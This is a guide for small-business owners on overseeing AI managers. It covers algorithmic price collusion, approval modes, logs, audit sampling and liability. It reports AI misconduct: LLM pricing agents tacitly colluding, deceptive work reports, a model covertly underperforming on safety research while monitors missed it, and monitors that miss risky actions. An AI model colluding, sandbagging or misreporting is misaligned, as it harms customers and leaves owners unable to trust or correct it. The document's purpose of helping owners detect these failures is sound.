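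The draft also found that margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. An owner who watched it carefully for the first six months would have seen nothing unusual, and by the time profits rose she might have credited something else. Economists needed a national price database to find the pattern. The economists know of no direct evidence that any station or software company broke the law.

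### How two programs keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two pet shops on the same street sell the same dog toy, which costs each of them $6. Sixty customers a day want one and will pay up to $10. They all go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge $10, each sells 30 toys and makes a profit of $120 a day.

One shop could cut its price to $9, win all 60 customers and make $180. But if the other shop's program responds the next day, both shops charge $7 that day and make only $30 each, then return to $10.

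| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price at $10 | $120 | $120 | $240 |
| Cut to $9, and the rival answers the next day | $180 | $30 | $210 |

The price cut loses $30 overall, so a program that plans more than one day ahead will leave the price at $10. This result depends on how quickly the other shop responds. If it took two days to react, the cut would earn $180 + $180 + $30 = $390 over three days, compared with $360 for keeping the price at $10. A busy shopkeeper may not notice a rival's offer for a week, but software can check every hour.

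Clark and Ershov report behaviour at the petrol stations that fits this example. Once all the stations in a local market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no quicker to follow an increase. Stations can do this without sending each other messages, so there would be no email to find or block, as there was in the vending simulations.

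Calvano and co-authors showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that programs can learn such a strategy by themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, in which software tries many prices and keeps updating its estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation. The programs were not told to cooperate and could not communicate, yet they arrived at prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts for several rounds, a little less severely each time. But such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that the result would matter in practice.

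### When the wording of a prompt changes the price

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. After each round, each copy received both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It also wrote plans for its next turn.

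The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. One told the model to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, where the two firms' combined profit came close to what a single owner of both could have made. The reminder gave the models no new information, since those given the first prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more.

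A shopkeeper could easily write the first prompt without meaning any harm. She might not benefit fully from it, because it sometimes led to prices higher than a monopolist would choose, and both firms would have earned more by charging less.

Some of the models' plans mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. Yet only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war. An owner who searched her AI manager's notes for mentions of price wars might find nothing, or a line such as "avoid drastic price drops", which most shopkeepers would consider good sense. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

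People can weaken the effect by staying involved. The toy example takes its numbers, apart from the $6 cost, from an experiment by Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*. Their 300 participants played five pricing games in pairs. Some set prices themselves, some could hand over a whole game to a program, and others could get its recommendations and override them. The table gives the average market price in the last game, on a scale where customers pay at most 4.

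| Who set the price | Average price |
|---|---|
| People only | 3.1 |
| People who could hand over the whole game | 2.7 |
| People who could override recommendations | 2.2 |

Two programs running without human intervention always charged 4. But many participants kept control and undercut the program, or overrode its advice and never got back to the high price. An owner who reviews every price may therefore charge her customers less and earn a smaller margin. This may not help many customers, because Clark and Ershov report that, according to software developers, a large majority of businesses using the programs let them run without human intervention.

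*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies competitors that use the same supplier in electricity markets, where outside companies provide bidding software to the operators of large batteries. It argues that a shared supplier can turn common information into similar bids, though one of its comparisons found no sign of this. The paper also cites research by Calder-Wang and Kim on rented housing, which found that a shared pricing program took competitors' profits into account, something a landlord who sets her own rents has no reason to do.

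### RealPage and the landlords' shared data

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. The two pet shops could see only each other's public prices, but these landlords gave RealPage confidential details of their leases, which could include the rent tenants actually paid. The software used this data to recommend rents to other landlords, who could set it to accept the recommendations automatically.

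Suppose two neighbouring landlords each advertise an empty flat for $2,000 a month. Normally, either might cut the rent to $1,900 to attract a tenant first. If both follow a program that has both landlords' figures and discourages rent cuts, both flats may stay at $2,000.

The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage relied on nonpublic, competitively sensitive information to set rents. It also alleged that some features limited rent reductions or brought competitors' prices into line, and that RealPage hosted meetings at which competing managers shared sensitive information. In November 2025, about a year after it sued, the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would have to:

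- stop using competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends rents
- train its models only on nonpublic data that is at least 12 months old
- remove or redesign the features that limited reductions or aligned prices
- stop surveying landlords for sensitive information
- accept a court-appointed monitor, for three years according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025)

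CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* reports that, under the settlement, the software could no longer accept recommended rents automatically unless the landlord chose to allow it. The settlement included no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court has approved settlements in that case. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. But landlords that had only used the software still paid. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and two other landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million (Law360,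 *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

Some states have passed their own laws. A New York law signed in October 2025 bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It bars businesses from using a shared pricing program that draws on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing another business into adopting the program's price.

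### What a small subscriber should ask

A pet shop is probably safe for now if its pricing software uses only the shop's own sales data and competitors' public prices. Clark and Ershov explain that adopting such software independently does not violate competition law in most countries, because the authorities look for communication between competitors. The risk is greater when a vendor pools its customers' private data. The landlords in the RealPage cases were large, and prosecutors may never pursue someone who owns four flats, but the conduct they objected to does not depend on a landlord's size. In New York, a small landlord who never asked where her software got its data might struggle to show that she had not been reckless.

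Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, in *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, suggest that its terms may signal what the authorities will accept from other pricing software. An owner can turn them into questions for her vendor:

- Does the program use other customers' prices, sales or vacancies that the public can't see?
- Does it use my private data to advise them?
- Does it treat price cuts differently from increases?
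- Does it change my prices without my approval?

She should get the answers in writing and choose another product if either of the first two is not a clear no. A vendor's promise is much easier to obtain than an explanation of the code, though it is not an audit. Baker McKenzie advises companies to pay attention to their pricing tools' models and data and to consult a lawyer, though a lawyer may cost a small shop more than its software.

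American officials may expect the owner to understand more about her pricing software than she can. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. Few owners could explain how a language model arrived at $46 for a bag of dog food, but they can control what information it receives. A general AI manager needs its own ban on competitors' private data, because it could ask for such data by email without a pricing vendor's involvement. The system prompt should forbid it to discuss prices with competitors or to accept their costs or future prices from a shared supplier.

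### Checking prices when profits are rising

When Claudius sold tungsten cubes below cost, money went missing. A price that is too high may bring in extra money for months. Suppose the pet shop and its nearest competitor both use pricing software, and the owner compares a bag of dog food in January and June:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's price | $30 | $30 |
| Her price | $40 | $46 |
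| Competitor's price | $41 | $47 |
| Bags sold per week | 50 | 46 |
| Her weekly profit | $500 | $736 |

Her profit on the dog food has risen by 47%, and she is still a dollar cheaper than her competitor. If she compared only her price with her competitor's, she would find nothing wrong, because both have gone up together. The supplier's invoice shows that her cost is the same as in January, but she now makes $16 on each bag instead of $10.

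Some owners would be delighted with the higher price, so whether this counts as misaligned behaviour depends on the owner. But her customers pay it, and some may be pensioners she has served for years. They could also leave all at once if a cheaper shop opened nearby. The owner needs to know about the higher price because she should be the one to decide whether to keep it.

Price limits are the easiest protection. Fish and colleagues note that many commercial pricing tools let a business set a minimum and a maximum. For the minimum, or floor, the owner can use

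floor = cost ÷ (1 − lowest acceptable margin)

With a cost of $30 and a lowest acceptable margin of 20%, the price floor is $37.50. It would have caught the AI manager's pricing error on the dog food from Tuesday to Thursday if the price was below that level. The owner may occasionally need to override the floor by hand, for example to clear food near its use-by date.

Many owners would set the ceiling relative to a competitor's price, say 10% above. If both shops do this, each shop's increase raises the other's ceiling, and a $40 bag can reach $58.56 in four steps without either program breaking its rule. A ceiling based on cost does not rise with a competitor's price. At 50% above the supplier's price, it would be $45, and the checkout software would have blocked the increase to $46 until the owner approved it. She should take the cost from the invoice herself, because an AI manager that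 can edit the cost figure can raise the ceiling.

A price can be too high and still fall under the ceiling, so the owner also needs to compare prices regularly. Once a month she could write down the supplier's price, her own price, the prices at two local competitors and the number sold for each of her 20 best-selling products. She can get the competitors' prices from their shelves or websites, but she should not phone to ask what they plan to charge. The comparison might take an hour, and she does not need to understand the software to do it.

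The comparison can also reveal prices that are bad for her own business. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) analyses a mathematical model of a program that learns from a firm's past sales but has no data on its competitor's prices. In the model, a person who lowers the program's price to match a cheaper competitor can, under certain conditions, increase the firm's revenue. A shopkeeper who walks past the other shop every morning may know the prices that her program lacks.

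She should check the product range as well as the prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which competing language models divided the products between them without communicating. If the pet shop's AI manager quietly stops stocking cat food while the competitor drops dog food, each shop faces less competition. A list of last month's best sellers will not show her which products have been dropped.

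### Does the software simply follow demand?

Defenders of pricing software argue that it often does what a good manager would do, only faster. It raises prices when demand is high and lowers them when goods go unsold or flats stand empty. Rents and fuel prices also rise for reasons unrelated to software. Better forecasts can make competition fiercer, because a firm that can predict high demand knows when undercutting rivals will be most profitable.

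This is a good defence of much everyday pricing, but it does not fit the petrol stations well. Stations without a local competitor could use the same software to predict demand, yet their margins did not rise, and in the 2021 draft their highest prices fell. The increase in small markets appeared only when every station had adopted the software, whereas better forecasting should have helped the first adopter too. Some doubt remains, because the researchers had to guess which stations had adopted it, and markets with several stations may differ from those with one in other ways.

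It is also uncertain how far the result applies to a pet shop. Petrol is nearly the same everywhere, and German stations can follow one another's prices minute by minute. A pricing program has much less to react to in a shop with hundreds of products and a competitor that writes its prices on cardboard. The risk of higher prices is greater for goods the shop sells online, where competitors' software can read every price.

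The owner can use her monthly figures to check roughly whether stronger demand explains a higher price. If it does, sales should usually hold up, and the price should come down again in a quiet month. In the dog food example, sales fell by 8% while both shops raised their prices, which makes stronger demand a less likely explanation. The higher price could also mean that $40 had been too low. She could lower the price to $43 for two weeks and count the bags sold, provided she tells the AI manager not to change it back.

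## Approvals, activity logs and summaries: what owners can catch

The monthly price comparison works because the owner collects the figures herself. For most other decisions she relies on what the software shows her, usually an approval prompt, a log of past actions or a short summary. Each can expose some mistakes, but the vendor decides when a prompt appears, and the AI manager often writes the summary.

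### What four products ask and show

In May 2026, Anthropic launched a package for small firms that connects Claude to tools such as QuickBooks for accounts and PayPal for invoices, disputes and refunds. In *Introducing Claude for Small Business*, the company promises that "you approve before anything sends, posts, or pays", and adds that an owner can let a task run from start to finish when she is ready.

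How often Claude asks for approval depends on a setting. The package runs inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes. In Manual mode, Claude asks before it uses any tool marked "Needs approval". In Auto mode, the same tools run without a prompt unless an automated check flags the action as risky. In Skip mode, they run without a prompt or an automated check.

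Auto is becoming the default on every paid plan except Enterprise, so most small businesses will get it. Anthropic warns that Auto's check can miss risky actions, and suggests that users watch closely or consider Manual when the work involves money or messages sent in their name. Most of an AI manager's work in a shop involves one or the other. The check looks for dangers such as data theft and prompt injection (instructions hidden in an email or web page to take control of the model). It would probably allow an order for twenty weeks' worth of cat litter, because an excessive order is not that kind of danger.

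An owner can set a tool to "Always ask", but later tapping "Always allow", even on her phone, overrides that setting. "Blocked" is stronger because it denies the tool in all three modes.

OpenAI's dots are assistants that keep working between chats. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Plus subscribers have had access too since 2 December, and that those in the United States can also use ChatGPT Wallet. The wallet has the strictest approval step of these products. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms each purchase with a check such as Face ID. Spending limits by amount, category or period are planned but not yet available, so for now the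 owner needs her bank to set a cap.

Signing in to websites takes less confirmation. The owner approves a saved login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Many shops buy from wholesalers on credit, so a dot signed in to a wholesaler's site might be able to place an order without a card, and so without the wallet's prompt. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* notes that ChatGPT's settings do not change what the connected account allows. If the wholesaler offers an order limit, the owner should set it in the wholesaler account.

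Sidekick, the assistant in Shopify's software for online shops, presents changes for review before applying them, according to Shopify's *Sidekick*. Intuit's Accounting Agent in QuickBooks groups the transactions it is most confident about so that the owner can post them all with one click, according to Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*. The agent also posts some transactions by itself, such as bank payments that match an invoice, and tells the owner afterwards. When Intuit announced the agent, it promised that the agent would never post anything "without your knowledge", which doesn't require the owner's approval.

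| Product | Asks the owner before | Can do without a new prompt | Record she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork in Auto mode | Permanently deleting files, or using "Always ask" tools | Use "Needs approval" tools that pass the check | Her task history |
| ChatGPT dots | Each Wallet purchase, and using a saved login | Return to a site while still signed in | A record of each purchase approval |
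| Shopify Sidekick | Applying changes | Make recommendations | The store's activity log |
| QuickBooks Accounting Agent | Posting the "ready to post" batch | Post some matched transactions | Notices of automatic posts |

Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. The owner can restore an old price in a minute and reverse a wrongly categorised payment in QuickBooks. She can't unsend a rude email, and a wholesaler may refuse to cancel a minimum order. A Wallet purchase keeps the card's usual protection for eligible disputes, such as defective goods, but a bank is unlikely to refund litter that she approved with her fingerprint and then regretted. She should therefore save her approvals for actions that are hard to reverse, including deletions, which have already caused trouble for two software founders.

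### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Most of the evidence on approvals comes from programmers, who use coding agents that ask permission to run commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably fine, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The more important figure is the share of bad requests they reject.

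There is better evidence that attention slips. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. These people know what the commands mean and take reviewing seriously. Some developers turn the approval prompts off, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

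*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a typical batch of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, 720 went beyond the agent's basic permissions and would have needed a person's approval. A second AI reviewed those 720 instead and rejected seven.

If the pet shop's AI manager took 120 actions a day and needed approval for the same share of them, the owner would get about nine prompts a day. If 1% of the actions she was asked to approve were bad, she would see a bad one about every twelve days, after approving roughly a hundred good ones. Her numbers could be quite different, since shop work involves more contact with outsiders than coding does.

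People are poor at finding things this rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Reading a purchase order is a different task from looking at a scan, but the owner has a similar problem because nearly every prompt she opens should be approved.

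Experienced users of coding agents seem to approve less and interrupt more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also stopped the agent partway in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent if the person is watching and recognises when the work starts to go wrong. A shopkeeper who is serving customers isn't watching the AI manager, and it may place a bad order overnight.

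Nonexperts also have trouble judging a plan in advance. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people supervise AI agents on six simulated everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments. The agents worked well when they had a good plan and people stepped in where necessary during the work. But people easily trusted an agent too much when its plan was plausible and wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about approving a plan once and then letting Claude run the whole job.

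An owner can make her approvals more useful by limiting their number. She might require approval only before the AI manager pays someone new, spends more than $200, writes to an authority, signs a contract or deletes records. If that leaves three requests a day, she can take a full minute over each.

The prompt also has to include the fact that makes the request bad. An owner who knows that litter sells well might say yes to "Approve $2,380 for cat litter?" She would be more likely to refuse if the prompt also showed that the shop sells about $120 worth at cost each week, since the order would last almost twenty weeks. The sales figure should come straight from the till, because an AI manager that proposes a mistaken order may also be mistaken about the sales.

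### Using an activity log after something goes wrong

The pet shop's log is too long to read through, but the owner can use it to investigate a single event. If her bank statement shows a strange payment at 2:05 on Tuesday afternoon, she only needs to read the entries around that time. If the log has 120 turns of 300 words each, spread evenly over 24 hours, one hour of it is about 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read.

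Shopify's activity log is more practical than one that includes the AI's reasoning, since it lists only changes to the store. Shopify keeps entries for 18 months. The owner can filter them but can't search by keyword or export them, and the log does not cover every action. Sidekick, Shopify's AI assistant, can open the log for her but can't answer questions about its contents.

Shopify says each entry in its activity log names the person, app or channel that made the change. This helps the owner only if the AI manager has its own login. If the AI signs in with her saved password, its changes will probably appear under her name, and six months later she may not remember whether she or the software cut the price of dog food. A separate staff account for the AI takes a few minutes to set up and also lets her restrict what the AI can change.

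Larger customers can get more records of what their agents do. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes logs that nobody can alter, which are usually available to eligible customers within half an hour. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise accounts can send a record of tool use, file access and human approvals to security software, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. This works well for a company with security staff, but a florist with a Team plan could turn the feature on and have no security software to receive the data.

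### When the manager reports on itself

An AI manager's report on its own work can be incomplete because the model that made a mistake also decides what is worth mentioning. For a fault to appear in the Friday summary, the AI manager has to recognise it as a fault, still have it in its notes or context window, and include it. The chance of all three is

P(reported) = P(recognised) × P(still available) × P(included)

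where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With made-up values of 50%, 80% and 90%, the owner hears about 36% of the faults. Telling the AI manager to be completely honest can raise only the last number. Even at 100%, she would hear about 40%.

Measured rates of false reporting depend on the model and the task. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses in typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, such as claims to have finished work that the model had not done. The rate for its earlier model o3 was 4.8%. At 2.1%, an owner who got one report a week would receive about one deceptive report a year. The figure is old and comes from ordinary chats, whereas long-running business tasks give a model more chances to go wrong.

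Omissions are more common. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. The models often dropped details that limited a finding, and some did so in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. An AI manager that did the same in a shop would turn "two of the five complaints are still open" into "dealt with complaints".

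A model can also do poor work without making a false statement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were presented as work on capabilities. The model did not tell anyone that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and a routine task like stocking dog food is unlikely to raise such doubts.

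Owners can still use OpenAI's method for measuring the gap. Its researchers compared the model's results on matched tasks, because reading the work alone had not revealed the problem. Similarly, a few times a year, the pet shop's owner can get her own quote for a product the AI manager has already bought. If the AI manager said it had searched the market and she finds a price 20% lower in ten minutes, she learns more from that than from its explanation.

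### People who did not notice a worse deal

Anthropic tested something close to this in Project Deal, an experiment with 69 of its employees. Each had a $100 budget and a Claude agent that negotiated with the other agents to buy and sell personal belongings for them. In the version of the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. The stronger agents sold for more and paid less, by roughly $2 to $3 an item on an average price of about $20. People with the weaker agents rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did. Instructions to negotiate aggressively made no clear difference to prices.

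An owner with a weak agent would find nothing wrong in her records, because every invoice would be genuine and the supplier would have delivered what it promised. She couldn't learn much from how satisfied she felt, either. A price gap of 12% would cost a shop that buys $5,000 of stock a month $600 a month. The real gap is probably smaller for cat litter than for a colleague's old bicycle, since wholesalers publish prices the owner can look up. It may be larger for things without a list price, such as repairs, insurance or a bulk contract.

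### How many transactions to check

An owner who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a share r of all transactions is bad. One randomly chosen transaction is fine with probability 1 − r, and n of them are all fine with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one bad transaction is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

This assumes that she recognises a bad transaction when she sees it. If she recognises only a share s, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − s × r)ⁿ. With 2% of transactions bad, the results are:

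| Random checks | She recognises every bad one | She recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 30 | 45% | 26% |
| 60 | 70% | 45% |
| 149 | 95% | 78% |

Thirty checks are more likely than not to miss the problem. For a 95% chance of catching it, the owner needs 149 checks, or 299 if she recognises only half of the bad transactions she checks. These figures apply to a large set of transactions. If the shop had only 200 that week and four were bad, 30 checks would have a slightly better chance of catching the problem, at 48%.

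Random checks are more likely to catch a fault the longer it continues. Ten checks a week make 150 in fifteen weeks, so an owner who would recognise the fault on sight has about a 95% chance of finding it by then. That may be acceptable for small overcharges. Random checks are very unlikely to catch a single $2,380 order, so she should check every large payment.

The owner has to draw the sample from an independent record. If the AI manager supplies the list of transactions and four bad ones are missing from it, she won't find them even if she checks every line. She should choose lines from the bank statement and ask for the invoice and delivery note behind each one. She can roll a die to pick the starting line and take every seventh one after that. The AI manager should not choose the sample or know in advance which payments she will check.

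To find refunds that the AI manager never paid, the owner has to start from a record of what should have happened. If the staff write down every returned bag of dog food in a book at the counter, she can pick five entries and look for each refund on the payment company's statement.

### A weekly report on one page

The page below uses invented figures for the pet shop in the week its balance fell by $1,900. Each line is marked "Evidence" if a study or the incidents at the AI-run businesses support it, or "Proposal" if it is reasonable but rests on judgement. Putting all the lines on one page is also a proposal.

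| Line | This week | Where the figure comes from | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | $14,200 to $12,300, with $5,850 in and $7,750 out | Bank statement | Evidence |
| Till and bank | Sales after refunds $5,940, received $5,850, card fees $90 | Till, bank and payment company | Evidence |
| Refunds | Five owed ($112), three paid ($60), oldest unpaid for nine days | Returns book and payment company | Evidence |
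| Largest payees | Cat litter $2,380, dog food $1,940 | Bank statement and invoices | Evidence |
| New payees | Cat litter wholesaler | Bank statement | Proposal |
| Price changes | 14, including dog food at $31, below its $37.50 floor | Till | Evidence |
| Discounts over 10% | Two, worth $26 | Till | Evidence |
| Complaints | Four, one without a reply after a day | Counter book and the owner's own address | Evidence |
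| Exceptions | One payment of $140 with no invoice | Bank statement and invoices | Proposal |

The owner can now explain why the balance fell by $1,900. Without the $2,380 payment for cat litter, it would have risen by $480. She has not lost that money, since the litter is in the stockroom, but she can't use it for wages until she sells the litter. She also has two late refunds to pay and an invoice to ask for.

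The evidence behind these lines varies in strength. The ACFE's cases support the bank and complaints lines, but they involved fraud by people rather than AI. The refund line rests on the simulated vending machines. The lines on prices, discounts and large payments come from mistakes that Claudius, Luna and Mona made in real businesses. Those cases show that the records would have exposed such mistakes, but not how many busy owners would have checked them.

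The new-payee line is based on auditors' practice of looking for payments to suppliers that don't exist. Checking it takes a few seconds and would also catch a payment to a company that the AI manager had found through a fraudulent email.

Every line should have a number each week, even if the number is zero. In a free-form summary the AI manager can leave out refunds without the owner noticing, whereas an empty box is obvious. She can also decide in advance what needs action, for example:

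- a gap of more than $50 between till and bank that card fees don't explain
- a refund unpaid after seven days
- any price outside its limits
- any first payment to a new supplier above $200

When a line crosses its limit, she should ask for a document instead of an explanation. She can phone the supplier to check whether the invoice for the $140 exists.

The AI manager can draft the page, as long as the owner opens the bank and till records herself and checks the totals against them. This might take her 45 minutes at first, and perhaps half that once she knows where everything is. If the bank and the payment company email their statements to an address the AI manager can't read, most of the work is copying about a dozen numbers.

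The page would not show that the AI manager had lied to a supplier to get a lower price, turned away a customer with a large order, or got a worse deal like those in Project Deal. The quotes she occasionally gets herself are the best check on prices, and the staff may hear about lost customers.

### A second AI or a bookkeeper?

An owner can afford to have a second AI model read the entire log. The week's 252,000 words are about 336,000 tokens, so one reading costs about 84 cents at $2.50 per million tokens, the listed price for GPT-5.6 Sol. The owner would need 17 hours to read the same log. A second model can also review actions before they happen. Trębacz and colleagues found that with their reviewing agent, OpenAI's coding sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the agent still caught many of the actions people would want stopped.

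Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* reported that the company's automated check missed 17% of real cases in which the coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Both companies studied programming, where a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, but it is harder to tell from an email that the shop doesn't need twenty weeks of litter. A supervisor can also simply agree with the manager, as Seymour Cash did.

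The owner can improve her chances of catching problems by choosing a reviewing model from a different company and giving it the bank statement, the invoices and her own copy of the rules. She should ask narrow questions, such as which payments have no matching invoice, and have the answers sent directly to her. If she only asks whether everything is all right, the reviewer may just repeat the manager's account.

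Built-in reviews are less independent. Intuit says the QuickBooks agent that suggests how to post transactions also looks for problems when the owner reconciles her accounts. This will probably catch many ordinary mistakes, but an agent that put a payment in the wrong category may well miss the error when it checks. Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business* suggests having Claude compare the books with PayPal's records, flag mismatches and write a commentary to send straight to the accountant. An accountant who receives only that document is reviewing Claude's summary, so the owner should also give the accountant read-only access to the bank account.

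A bookkeeper may know things that neither model does. Someone who does the accounts for several shops can tell that $2,380 is a strange amount for a pet shop to spend on litter, and may know that the wholesaler has a bad reputation. The bookkeeper also has a professional reputation to lose and, unlike a vendor whose software checks its own AI manager, no reason to defend the AI. At $50 an hour, two hours a month would cost $100, which is as much as most owners in the Goldman Sachs survey spend on AI altogether.

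Monthly visits are slow, however. Take the fault from earlier that loses $40 a day. A bookkeeper who checks every 30 days and catches it nine times in ten leaves an average loss of

$40 × 30 × (1/0.9 − 1/2) ≈ $733

With a weekly check, the owner loses $420 on average, even if she catches the fault only half the time. For a steady loss like this, a mediocre weekly check is therefore better than a very good monthly one. The bookkeeper is more useful for mistakes the owner would never recognise however often she checked, such as the wrong sales tax on dog treats.

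If an owner can afford a bookkeeper or an AI that sends her three questions every Friday, but not both, the better choice depends on her weaknesses. If she reads her bank statement every week but doesn't understand tax, she should pay the bookkeeper. If she never opens the statement, she might get more from the AI, provided she answers its questions.

She can test either reviewer by planting errors. She makes ten changes to a copy of last month's records, such as doubling an invoice, deleting a refund and adding a supplier that doesn't exist, and counts how many the reviewer finds. She should not feel safe with a reviewer that finds only four. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a reviewer that catches only 74% of such errors would still find all ten about one time in twenty. The test also covers only the kinds of error she thought to plant, so she should ask the bookkeeper to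 suggest a few.

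## Who is liable for an AI manager's decisions

Even a good reviewer finds some mistakes only after a customer, supplier or job applicant has relied on them. The owner usually has to pay for these mistakes. The law generally treats software as part of the business that uses it, so an AI manager's promise counts as the business's own. The owner may be able to recover some of the money from the vendor, but her contract probably makes that difficult.

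### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested he could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. Employees later told him the airline did not allow this. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but refused a refund and pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

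Moffatt claimed C$880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that he had not followed the proper procedure and that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal, not the airline, described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity", though news reports often attribute the phrase to the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote, in the paragraph that Low (2024) quotes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, that the airline had not explained its position and was "in effect" treating the chatbot as responsible for itself. He called this "a remarkable submission".

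Rivers ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. He found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also rests on negligence, so a business that had tested its chatbot carefully might have had a better defence. But linking to the right answer did not help the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website and double-check another. An owner whose AI manager wrongly promises someone a $20 refund is normally better off paying it, since even a successful defence would take time worth more than $20.

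### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars certain defendants in civil cases from arguing that AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed somebody.

This is a limited change. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with that argument, and noted that an injured person must still prove the rest of the case. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about the AI. The final law expressly allows evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault.

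A pet-shop owner in California therefore can't defend herself by saying that the AI did it, though she can ask the court to put part of the blame on the vendor if, for example, a faulty update removed her price limits. To prove that the update was at fault, she would need to know what it changed, and the vendor has most of the records.

### Orders and bargains

Most of an AI manager's work is making ordinary contracts. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that lets software make a contract for its user even if no person has looked at the terms. The owner therefore probably has to pay for her twenty weeks' supply of cat litter, because the wholesaler received a normal order from the shop's address.

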